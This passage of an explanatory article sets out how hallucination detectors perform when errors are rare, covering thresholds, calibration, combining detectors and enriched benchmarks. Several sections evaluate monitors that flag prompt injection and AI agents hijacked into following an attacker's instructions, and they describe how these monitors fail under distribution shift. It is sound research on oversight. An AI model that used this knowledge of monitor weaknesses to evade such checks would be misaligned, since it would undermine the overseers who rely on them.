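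Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, give practical reasons for choosing 1%. They argue that real systems often need false-positive rates below 1%, because when a detector wrongly flags a correct answer, the system may regenerate or try to correct it, which takes computing time and keeps the user waiting. In one experiment, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters judged whether answers agreed with a reference text, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. The table shows results for three of the six datasets and the average over all six.

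| Dataset | Recall at the default threshold | False-positive rate at the default threshold | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 95.6% | 4.2% | 57.4% | 96.0% |
| RAGTruth | 75.6% | 12.2% | 6.9% | 32.5% |
| DROP | 76.4% | 45.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Average of six | 82.9% | 17.3% | 35.4% | 60.5% |

At a prevalence of 0.2%, the average rates imply a precision of about 1% at the default threshold and about 7% at the stricter one. The stricter threshold loses more than half of the recall but removes an even larger share of the false alarms.

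Chegini and colleagues attribute much of the lost recall to the written reasoning. As the model reasons, its probabilities move toward 0 or 1, so its wrong verdicts end up with nearly the same extreme scores as its correct ones. Reasoning generally improved accuracy at the default threshold but reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would often have picked the worse detector for use at that rate. In the related task of recognizing unsafe text, a fine-tuned model's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

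*GridAnchor* (2026), which checks the messages of AI agents that manage energy systems, also reports recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, but other papers use different limits. *HalluGuard* (2026) reports recall at 5% and 10%, on the grounds that real systems must keep false positives low. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) allows 30%, at which its detector finds 66% to 88% of hallucinations on three sets of questions, and notes that users would have to check this limit against their own needs and the consequences of unnecessary warnings. *WaveDetect* (2026), which detects machine-generated text, uses 0.1%.

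*D²HScore* (2025) instead fixes recall at 95% and reports the false-positive rate. For the bell-curve detector, that rate is 10%, so finding 19 of the 20 hallucinations takes roughly 1,020 alarms.

An alarm rate of 1% can mean different things in different papers, because the rate depends on what counts as one decision. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) considers detectors that check a text token by token, a token being a word or part of one. In a correct text of about 120 tokens, such a detector has about 120 chances to raise a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of correct texts, the rate per token has to be near 0.01%. If the detector instead flagged 1% of correct tokens independently, about 70% of correct texts would contain a false alarm.

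The choice of correct outputs matters at least as much. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which are instructions inserted into a text to redirect a language model. One detector caught 98.4% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary inputs. On hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that resemble attacks, its false-positive rate was at least 15.5% at every threshold that caught at least half of the injections. A hallucination detector could show the same gap if it gives correct answers about obscure people scores similar to those of invented answers.

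### Scores too coarse for the limit

Tied scores make the choice of a top 20 arbitrary, and they can also prevent a detector from reaching either kind of 1% limit. If 300 of 10,000 outputs tie for the highest score, the detector can flag 3% of outputs or none. Ties affect models that state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared such stated confidence with the probability that the same model assigned to its verdict, using nine datasets of safe and unsafe text. The two scores ranked most texts similarly. But when the model did not reason, average recall at 1% false positives was 30.6% with the probabilities and 10.0% with the stated confidence. Recall with the stated confidence was zero on five of the datasets.

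*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a similar drop for detectors of malicious activity by AI agents. A Qwen language model caught 73.2% of malicious sessions at a false-positive rate of 7.3%. When the false-positive rate was limited to 5%, its recall fell to 0.7% because of tied scores.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) tests systems that warn when an agent's task is about to fail. Under a nominal limit of 10%, 25 of its 48 runs raised no alerts. Successful tasks in the calibration data had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting at that level would have exceeded the limit. An evaluator should therefore check how many distinct scores lie near the top before promising a particular rate.

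### Choosing a figure other than 1%

The ceilings on precision and recall at k apply here too. In the running example, a 1% alarm rate produces 100 alarms for 20 hallucinations, so no detector can exceed 20% precision. The bell-curve detector would find about 14 of the 20, for a precision of 14%. When hallucinations are more common than alarms, recall is limited instead. At a prevalence of 10%, a detector that flags 1% of outputs can find at most a tenth of the hallucinations.

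The 1% figure is a convention about workload. A translation agency that can check 50 of its 10,000 daily translations should use an alarm rate of 0.5%, its review capacity divided by its output. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which evaluates fault detectors for industrial plants, similarly bases its limit on how often a detector makes a decision. One decision every 30 seconds comes to 2,880 a day, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 29 false alarms a day.

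Another way to choose the threshold is to weigh missed hallucinations against unnecessary checks. Suppose that missing a hallucination is C times as bad as checking a correct output. Flagging an output is then worthwhile if the odds that it is a hallucination are better than 1 to C. For the bell-curve detector at a prevalence of 0.2%, this rule gives the following thresholds.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best alarm rate | Alarms per 10,000 outputs | Hallucinations found, out of 20 |
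|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 37 | 11 |
| 34 | 1% | 100 | 14 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 237 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 1,120 | 19 |

Someone who sets a 1% alarm rate with this detector in effect treats one missed hallucination as about as bad as 34 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable for news translation, but it is probably far too low for a legal filing.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does in response. *HALMES* (2026) describes a system that intervenes when a model that answers questions about images seems about to hallucinate. The strictest limit tested, 5% false positives, left the fewest hallucinations in the finished text. Looser limits triggered more interventions and increased errors. *RODS* (2025), by contrast, found that correcting generated images did not make them worse when they had been flagged by mistake. *RODS* suggests a lower threshold for uses such as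 medical imaging, where a missed hallucination could be dangerous.

### How many outputs calibration needs

The threshold comes from a sample, so the true alarm rate will differ from the target. Suppose the evaluator sets the threshold at the r-th highest of n scores. The score of a new output from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps above, below and between the sorted scores, and r of those gaps lie above the threshold. The expected alarm rate is therefore r/(n + 1). *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which detects coordinated probing of a web service by many AI agents, applies this rule to 299 samples of harmless traffic. It sets the threshold at the third-highest score, which gives an expected alarm rate of 3/300, or 1%.

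This is only an average over many possible samples, so *SwarmReconGuard* does not guarantee a 1% false-positive rate in production. If the scores have no ties, the true alarm rate of a particular threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r.

| Calibration outputs | Outputs at or above the threshold | 95% range of the true alarm rate | Average alarms per 10,000 new outputs |
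|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 12 to 275 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 48 to 170 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 81 to 120 |

With 200 outputs, the two highest scores determine the 1% threshold, and a single unusual output can move it a long way. The relative error depends mainly on r, so a 1% threshold needs about ten times as many calibration outputs as a 10% threshold to be equally reliable. Calibrating for an alarm rate requires no labels, so using 10,000 outputs is often practical. Collecting 10,000 verified correct outputs to set a false-positive rate would be much harder.

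Some proposals rely on far smaller samples. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), which detects hallucinated tool use by AI agents, suggests calibrating its threshold on 50 to 100 examples. It doesn't claim a 1% alarm rate, and a sample that small could not support one. With 50 examples, even a threshold set at the highest score would flag about 2% of new outputs on average. With 100, the average would be about 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 3.6%.

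*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) measured this variation for a detector of watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI output. It repeated the calibration on 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 items, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. The resulting rates averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the 200 items set the threshold and the other 800 tested it, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is enough to explain the variation.

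A larger test set would not have corrected those thresholds. More test data reduce the uncertainty about a threshold's actual rate, but only more calibration data bring that rate closer to the target. *MEMSAD* (2026), which detects tampering with the stored memory of AI agents, has a formula with a separate term for each of these two sources of error.

### When the outputs change

Even a well-calibrated threshold can fail when the model or its inputs change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies safety detectors whose thresholds stay fixed while developers update the underlying model. It counts a detector as damaged if the update at least doubles its false-positive rate or cuts it by at least half. Calibration error alone can be that large before any update. With a 1% target, more than a third of thresholds set on 200 outputs would have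 a true alarm rate at least double the target or at most half of it.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate again on recent outputs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested how well this works without labels. They used detectors that flag AI agents following an attacker's instructions, based on traces, which are records of the agents' tool calls. They trained the detectors on traces from four fields, including email and banking, and tested them on a fifth with entirely different tools.

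One detector, a logistic regression, wrongly flagged 12% to 32% of harmless traces, depending on the field, when its training data included that field. When the field was left out of training, it wrongly flagged 50% to 72%. Abbasi and colleagues then used 200 unlabeled traces from the left-out field to reset the threshold so that the detector would raise alerts at its original rate. This reduced the false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%.

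Resetting the threshold had a different drawback for a second detector, which reads the order of the tool calls. Its recall had been 68% before the change of field. With the reset threshold, it was 12% to 27%, assuming that 2% of traces came from hijacked agents. The detector had become much worse at ranking traces, and its AUROC had fallen from above 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.74. A loss of recall of about this size is expected at that AUROC. If the scores of hijacked and normal traces follow two bell curves with an AUROC of 0.7, recall is about 20% at this detector's original alert rate of 6%.

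The shift was extreme, since the traces were synthetic and no tool appeared in more than one field. But the reason for the failure is general. A percentile threshold controls how many outputs the detector flags, whether or not the detector still works. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that a single calibrated threshold is a simple and effective way to monitor language models, but that the quality of the underlying signal limits how well the monitor works.

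Frequent recalibration can also hide an increase in hallucinations. Suppose prevalence in the running example rises from 0.2% to 2%. With the old threshold, the bell-curve detector would raise about 226 alarms instead of 100, and someone would probably notice. If the evaluator resets the threshold to flag 1%, the detector again raises 100 alarms. Precision rises from 14% to about 89%, but the number of missed hallucinations grows from 6 to about 110. It is safer to record, before each reset, how many alarms the old threshold would have raised. A rise in that number can also mean that correct outputs are scoring higher, so people have to read some of the flagged outputs to find out which has happened.

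### Requiring two detectors to agree

An evaluator can reduce false alarms further by flagging an output only when two detectors both flag it. Let joint recall be the share of hallucinations that both flag, and let the joint false-positive rate be the share of correct outputs that both flag. Then

joint alarm rate = prevalence × joint recall + (1 − prevalence) × joint false-positive rate

If two detectors decide independently within each group (hallucinations and correct outputs), their joint recall and joint false-positive rate are the products of their individual rates. Suppose both are as good as the detector in the running example, with a 1% alarm rate, a recall of 71% and a false-positive rate of 0.86%. Their joint recall is 50%, and their joint false-positive rate is 0.0074%. Among 10,000 outputs, both flag about 10 hallucinations and fewer than one correct output. Requiring both to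 flag an output raises precision from 14% to 93% and lowers the alarm rate from 1% to about 0.11%.

Together, the detectors lose fewer than a third of the hallucinations that the first one found (a factor of 0.71) but remove more than 99% of its false alarms (a factor of 0.0086). They lose even fewer hallucinations if they tend to recognize the same ones, and at best they would keep all 14.

The main risk is that both detectors raise the same false alarms. If the second detector also flags 10% of the first one's false alarms, about nine remain instead of fewer than one, and precision falls to roughly 54%. This could easily happen when both detectors react to the same feature, such as rare words, so combining two detectors that use different kinds of information is better than combining two versions of one method.

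Xu and colleagues' test sets allow a rough check of the independence assumption. Their own classifier uses how much each source word contributes to the translation. They paired it with LASER, which compares the meanings of the source and the translation, and with XLM-R, a multilingual language model they had trained on artificial hallucinations. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their published precision, recall and label counts, with the rates that independence would predict in parentheses.

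| Pair | Recall of each | Joint recall | False-positive rate of each | Joint false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, with LASER | 76%, 54% | 46% (41%) | 9.0%, 9.8% | 0% (0.9%) |
| English–Chinese, with LASER | 86%, 64% | 60% (55%) | 4.6%, 19.9% | 1.3% (0.9%) |
| English–Chinese, with XLM-R | 86%, 83% | 72% (71%) | 4.6%, 1.7% | 0.7% (0.08%) |

Joint recall was slightly higher than independence predicts in all three cases. The results for false alarms were mixed. The last pair shared about nine times as many false alarms as predicted, but this was only about two translations, so the estimate is very uncertain. On the 10,000 news translations, where each classifier flagged 1%, each pair raised around ten alarms, and more than 80% were correct.

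Part of the gain in precision comes from raising fewer alarms. If a single bell-curve detector flagged only its 11 highest-scoring outputs, its precision would be about 62%. The fair comparison for a pair of detectors with 93% precision is therefore this stricter single detector, not the one that raises 100 alarms with 14% precision.

The low joint alarm rate also leaves most of the review budget unused. Two independent detectors could each flag about 9% of outputs to raise 100 joint alarms. They would then both flag about 18 of the 20 hallucinations, compared with 14 for a single detector that raises 100 alarms. The evaluator could also average the two scores into one ranking and set any threshold on it. Chegini and colleagues averaged a model's scores with and without reasoning. On CovidQA, the averaged score had a recall of 79.2% at 1% false positives, compared with 70.6% and 26.6% for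 the separate scores.

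## Constructed benchmarks and what happens when errors are made rare

Collecting natural hallucinations takes a lot of labor. At the running example's prevalence of 0.2%, people would have to read about 500,000 outputs to find 1,000 hallucinations, and each output may need several readers. For TRIVIA+, a set of answers to questions about supplied articles, up to six annotators labeled each sentence of an answer, and the longest article has 94,000 characters. Researchers therefore usually test detectors on enriched test sets, which have a much higher proportion of hallucinations than ordinary output.

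Some researchers inject errors into correct text, for instance by replacing a few words. Others prompt a language model to answer wrongly. Still others leave the outputs as they are and select the suspicious ones for labeling. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+ by selection and compared it with three other benchmarks in which a model answers from a supplied text.

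| Benchmark | Answers | Share hallucinated | Origin of the hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions) | 20,000 | 50% | GPT-3.5, prompted to answer wrongly |
| Dolly (NC) | 100 | 44.5% | ordinary answers from seven models |
| TRIVIA+ | 3,224 | 35% | ordinary answers from three models, after selection |
| RAGTruth (questions) | 989 | 29.1% | ordinary answers from six models |

To build TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues put questions from five existing datasets to a large commercial model. They kept the questions where the model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below 0.1, where 1 is complete overlap), then put those questions to two smaller models. Even among the selected answers, hallucinations were more common when overlap was lower, making up 37% of answers with a score below 0.01 and 20% of the rest.

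Selection does not alter the text, but it can miss a hallucination that repeats the reference answer with one wrong date. Chen and colleagues checked for such a bias and found that detectors' AUROCs differed by at most about 0.05 between the two groups. But both groups fall below the 0.1 overlap cutoff, so the check did not cover the high-overlap answers that selection removed.

Prompting has a different weakness, in that a model told to write something false may write something true. In *HALLMARK*, the benchmark of references mentioned earlier, the larger public split originally had 113 entries that a language model had supposedly invented. A later check against live databases found that 23 were real papers, even though a filter had already removed about 12% of the generated entries for resembling real ones.

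### Prompted hallucinations are easier to find

Chen and colleagues compared detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. One detector was a Mistral language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately on labeled examples from each benchmark. Another, SelfCheckGPT, checks an answer for contradictions with additional answers to the same question. The simplest detector used a prompt to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether the article supports the whole answer.

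| Detector | F1 on HaluEval | F1 on RAGTruth | F1 on TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 86.9% | 34.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude as judge | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on prompted hallucinations and mediocre on natural ones. (Chen and colleagues summarize its F1 on natural hallucinations as 66–69%, slightly higher than their detailed results.) Differences in how common hallucinations were in each dataset don't explain the gap, because the detector's AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, also fell from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. Prompted hallucinations apparently have a style that a detector can learn. The true gap may be even wider, since this detector and SelfCheckGPT used the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test data.

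The test set also changed which detector scored best. Claude as judge had the lowest F1 of the six detectors on HaluEval and the highest on TRIVIA+, though its lead there was small. Someone using HaluEval to choose a detector for natural hallucinations could therefore have got the ranking wrong as well as the scores.

At a prevalence of 0.2%, the fine-tuned detector's results on HaluEval imply a precision of roughly two-thirds, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Its results on TRIVIA+ imply a precision of 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of 30%.

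F1 is also hard to compare between test sets because it contains precision and so depends on prevalence. On TRIVIA+, Claude as judge had an F1 of 71% for articles under 1,000 characters and 62% for those over 5,000. Prevalence could explain this whole drop. Hallucinations appeared in 40% of the answers about short articles and 28% of those about long ones, which would lower F1 by about 9 points even if the judge's recall and false-positive rate were the same for both. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell by 22 points, so it probably did get worse on long articles.

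### False references at a prevalence of 2%

*HALLMARK* contains 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,490 are false. In its two main public splits, 54% and 62.5% of entries are false. An entry counts as a hallucination if the cited work does not exist or if a real work appears with the wrong authors, title or conference. The correct entries come mostly from papers at five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023.

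Most of the false entries are real references with injected errors. In the larger public split, 410 of the 606 false entries were made this way, for example by changing the title "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want". A language model wrote another 90, and 60 fill a template with real or plausible details. Only the remaining 46 come from published papers.

Because every error has a known type, the benchmark allows comparisons that would be very hard to make on ordinary references. GPT-5.1 caught every entry with an invented conference, but only 58% of those with a slightly altered title and 45% of those with another paper's authors. It also caught 85% of the altered entries but only 66% of those written by a language model. Its overall recall of 84% therefore depends on how many entries of each type the benchmark contains.

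The main comparison covers 12 language models working from memory, the newest from April 2026, and a simple program that checks whether an entry's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, resolves. The false-positive rates of these 13 tools range from 4.3% for the DOI check to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

To estimate how the tools would perform when false references are rare, *HALLMARK* holds each tool's recall and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the prevalence in the precision formula. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 references, of which 2%, or 200, are false. GPT-5.1 has a recall of 83.7%, so it finds 167 of them. Its false-positive rate is 41.1%, so it also flags 4,028 of the 9,800 correct references. Its precision is therefore 167 out of 4,195, or 4.0%, compared with about 71% on the benchmark itself.

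The table repeats the calculation for seven of the tools. The 54% column shows the precision that the same rates imply on the benchmark's larger public split.

| Tool | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall / false-positive rate | Precision at 54% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 33.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 87% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
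| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 5.7 | 87% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| DOI check | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 86% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 86% | 20.8% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 71% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 61% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

At a prevalence of 2%, even the best of these tools would raise about five false alarms for every true one. The 2% is a rough guess, because published audits usually count affected papers (53 out of 4,841 at one conference) rather than false references. The share of references that are false is probably much lower than the share of papers containing one. At a prevalence of 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would be under 5%.

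The table omits bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that looks up references in databases. Its precision would be 24.8% at 2%, but the same researchers developed it alongside the benchmark. This result is better read as an upper limit because the program's checks partly match the error types in the test.

### Why the order stays the same

The tools in the table rank in the same order in all three precision columns, as the odds form of the precision formula predicts. Lowering the share of items with errors from the benchmark's 54% to 2% divides each tool's ratio of true to false alarms by 58. The ratio falls from about 11 to 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2.4 to 0.04 for GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro stays ahead, but most of its alarms are now false, even though it seemed very reliable on the benchmark.

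In practice, the order is only nearly fixed because the rates are estimates. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 have ratios of 5.9 and 5.7, and a difference that small could easily reverse on another sample. Larger gaps are more dependable. When the researchers reworded the prompt, a model's false-positive rate moved by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models they tested changed little.

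F1 is not stable in this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest F1 of the twelve language models on the benchmark, at 62.7%, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5.1. At a prevalence of 2%, the same recall and false-positive rates give an F1 of 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8% for GPT-5.1. An editor who chose by F1 on the enriched set would have rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest precision.

An editor may still prefer a detector with lower precision if it misses fewer errors. Among the 10,000 references, Gemini 2.5 Pro would miss 105 of the 200 false ones and raise 490 false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 would miss only 17 but raise about 1,580 false alarms. The choice again depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to do extra checking.

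Giving a model access to databases did not solve the problem. With up to five searches per entry, GPT-5.1's recall rose to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate rose to 47.8%, so precision at a 2% error rate would still be 4.0%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers.

A controlled test on the larger public split supports this explanation. It searched three databases using a fixed title-matching rule. Flagging an entry when at least one database lacked the title gave a recall of 83.5% and a false-positive rate of 72.9%. Flagging it only when all three lacked the title cut the false-positive rate to 4.9%, much as requiring two detectors to agree does. However, recall fell to 25.1%, because an entry with a real title but the wrong authors still produces a match. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate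 rose from 1.1 to 5.1, about as good as the DOI check.

Reading only a model's most confident flags helps if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. For Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, confidence was almost unrelated to correctness. Both reported a median confidence of 95% for their correct verdicts and for their wrong ones. An editor with time for 20 references would therefore gain little by sorting either model's flags by confidence.

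### Rare attacks and the mix of harmless cases

Research on detectors of hijacked AI agents uses similarly enriched tests. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations published up to September 2026. In the test sets that mixed attacks or other anomalies with normal traces, between 16% and 86% of the traces were positive. None of the evaluations varied that share to test its effect. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some that did.

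Abbasi and colleagues then varied the share of attacked traces, using 831 attacked and 825 harmless traces from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. Their logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. About 80% of its alerts on the test set were correct, but if only 2% of traces were attacked, its precision would fall to 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for each true one. The detector that reads the order of tool calls had a moderately higher AUROC, 0.936, but its precision at 2% prevalence would be about three times as high, 23.8%, because it flagged only 4.5% of the harmless traces.

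The harmless traces included 225 hard negatives, which resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of the 600 ordinary ones. If w is the share of hard negatives among the harmless traces, then

false-positive rate = w × 38.7% + (1 − w) × 11.8%

The benchmark has a w of 27%, which gives the overall rate of 19%. Changing w changes precision even though prevalence stays at 2%.

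| Harmless traces | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% | 9.7% to 14.5% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% to 8.8% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% | 3.4% to 4.7% |

Replacing all the ordinary traces with hard negatives lowers precision as much as a fall in prevalence from 2% to about 0.6% would. Benchmark builders choose the mix of the two, often without knowing what it is in ordinary use. A projected precision is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports which correct outputs the test contained.

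### Re-weighting a test set

An evaluator can make errors rare in an existing test set by discarding most of them. In a set of 825 harmless and 831 attacked traces, a prevalence of 2% would require keeping only 17 attacked traces and discarding the other 814. The result would then depend heavily on which 17 were kept.

To re-weight, the evaluator measures recall on all 831 attacked traces and the false-positive rate on all 825 harmless ones, then puts the target prevalence into the precision formula. At 2% prevalence, this is equivalent to counting each attacked trace as about one-fiftieth of a trace. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacked traces instead, and the interval for the logistic regression at 2% was 2.46 times as wide. Narrowing an interval that much by collecting more data would normally take about six times as many traces.

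The same method can re-weight average precision, which summarizes the whole ranking. For a target prevalence π, the evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and computes

average precision at π = Σ (increase in recall at this threshold) × (precision at this threshold and prevalence π)

For the logistic regression, this gives 0.52 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%. The figures are comparable because they come from the same traces and differ only in prevalence.

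Re-weighting cannot make up for a shortage of correct outputs. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested, a classifier that uses the words in a trace, flagged none of the 825 harmless traces, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Its precision would then be at least 77% at a prevalence of 2%, but at 0.2% the lower bound would fall to about 25%.

This is a general drawback of balanced test sets. They contain many hallucinations, which makes recall easy to estimate, but relatively few correct outputs, which determine precision when errors are rare. In the running example, a precision of at least 50% requires a false-positive rate of no more than 0.18%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below this limit takes about 1,700 correct outputs with no false alarms, while the larger public split of *HALLMARK* has 513 correct outputs.

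### When the scores do not stay as they were

Every projection here assumes that only prevalence changes between the test set and ordinary use. For recall and the false-positive rate at a given threshold to stay the same, hallucinations must have the same score distribution in both settings, and so must correct outputs.

That assumption is often doubtful because prevalence rarely changes by itself. The wrong-answer rates of 2.5% and 93% in *HalluScan* came from different sets of questions, and harder questions may also make a model's correct answers look less certain. With the small models in *HalluScan*, three of six detection methods even tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

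Two other test sets in *HALLMARK* show how much the type of material matters. The first has 341 references to journal articles, which ChatGPT produced for literature reviews on 42 topics and two researchers had checked by hand. The second has 148 false entries and 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, which are too recent for many of the models to have seen in training. The table projects precision at the same 2% prevalence from the published recall and false-positive rates on each set.

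| Model | Main public split | ChatGPT's references | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4% | 23% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 17% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

On ChatGPT's references, the four models ranked in the same order as on the main split, but precision was roughly twice as high for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On recent papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost most of its advantage over GPT-5.1. Many models treated unfamiliar papers as invented. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 10% to 60%. Their recall also rose, but only because they flagged most entries. Sonnet 4.6 did not have this problem, although it may have seen some of the recent papers in training.

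A commercial model can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran Opus 4.7 on the main split in May and again in September 2026, with the same prompt and settings. Its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% and its recall from 75% to 91%, so its projected precision at 2% prevalence fell from 17.6% to 10.7%. With its May results, Opus 4.7 would have ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

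The agent detectors' performance depended even more on the benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of real models. None ranked the new traces better than chance. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of the harmless traces and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so its precision would roughly equal the prevalence of hijacked traces.

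The word-based classifier, which had been almost perfect on AgentDrift, did no better. It had learned accidental features of the synthetic data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones. The fine-tuned detector's near-perfect score on HaluEval may have a similar cause.

A detector can perform very differently on two benchmarks even if it was trained on neither. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it caught 87% to 88% of hijacked traces on both AgentDojo and AgentDrift, but it also flagged 3.8% of harmless traces on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. If 2% of traces were hijacked, precision would be 32% at AgentDojo's false alarm rate and 5.4% at AgentDrift's.

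An evaluator has to run the detector on ordinary outputs and check what it flags, because re-weighting does not show which of these two figures to expect in ordinary use.

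## Searching ordinary machine translations for hallucinations

By 2022, machine translation researchers were running detectors on ordinary output and reading the translations that were flagged. They used small translation networks that large language models have since surpassed, so the hallucination rates they found are a poor guide to current systems. Their procedures and the statistical limits on their results still apply.

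In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) called a hallucination natural if the model produced it on unaltered input. They distinguished detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory ones, which repeat a phrase. In their oscillatory example, the model translated a German sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas into an English one that contains "has been in the" three times.

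Identifying such cases by hand slowed their experiments, so they proposed an approximate automatic rule. According to *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), the rule starts with the 1% of translations that have the lowest quality scores. It flags one of these if its most repeated four-word phrase occurs at least two more times than the source's most repeated phrase, or if the model gave the same translation for several different sentences. The final alarm rate was therefore below 1%.

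### Pooling the most suspicious translations

Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to know which detectors work when hallucinations occur at their natural rate. They trained a German–English model on two-thirds of a standard dataset and translated the remaining third. After removing poorly matched sentence pairs, they had about 1.3 million translations left.

They compared ten methods. Some measure how far a translation differs from a human reference translation, and others look for unusual patterns inside the translation model. One of the simplest is the average log-probability of the translation:

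(1/L) × Σ log P(token | source, earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigned to each one. A low average means the model had little confidence in its output.

For each method with a continuous score, Guerreiro and colleagues took the 250 worst-scored translations and drew another 250 from the worst 0.4%, about 5,000 translations. They chose 0.4% because earlier studies had reported hallucination rates between 0.2% and 2%, and expected a rate near the lower end. Many translations appeared on several lists, so the professional translators had 3,415 to label.

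| Label | All annotated translations | Flagged for a repeated phrase | Flagged for a repeated translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 0 | 18 |
| Error, but not a hallucination | 1,073 | 0 | 19 |
| Oscillatory hallucination | 86 | 32 | 2 |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully detached hallucination | 118 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 3,415 | 32 | 47 |

The methods had flagged nearly all of these translations as suspicious, but only 294 (9%) were hallucinations and 60% were correct. The definition of hallucination was narrow, and a wrong name or date counted as an ordinary error because it was still an attempt to translate that part of the source.

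The last two columns show the results for the two conditions in Raunak and colleagues' rule. Every translation flagged for a repeated phrase was a hallucination, but this condition found only 32 of the 294. The other condition had a precision of 21%.

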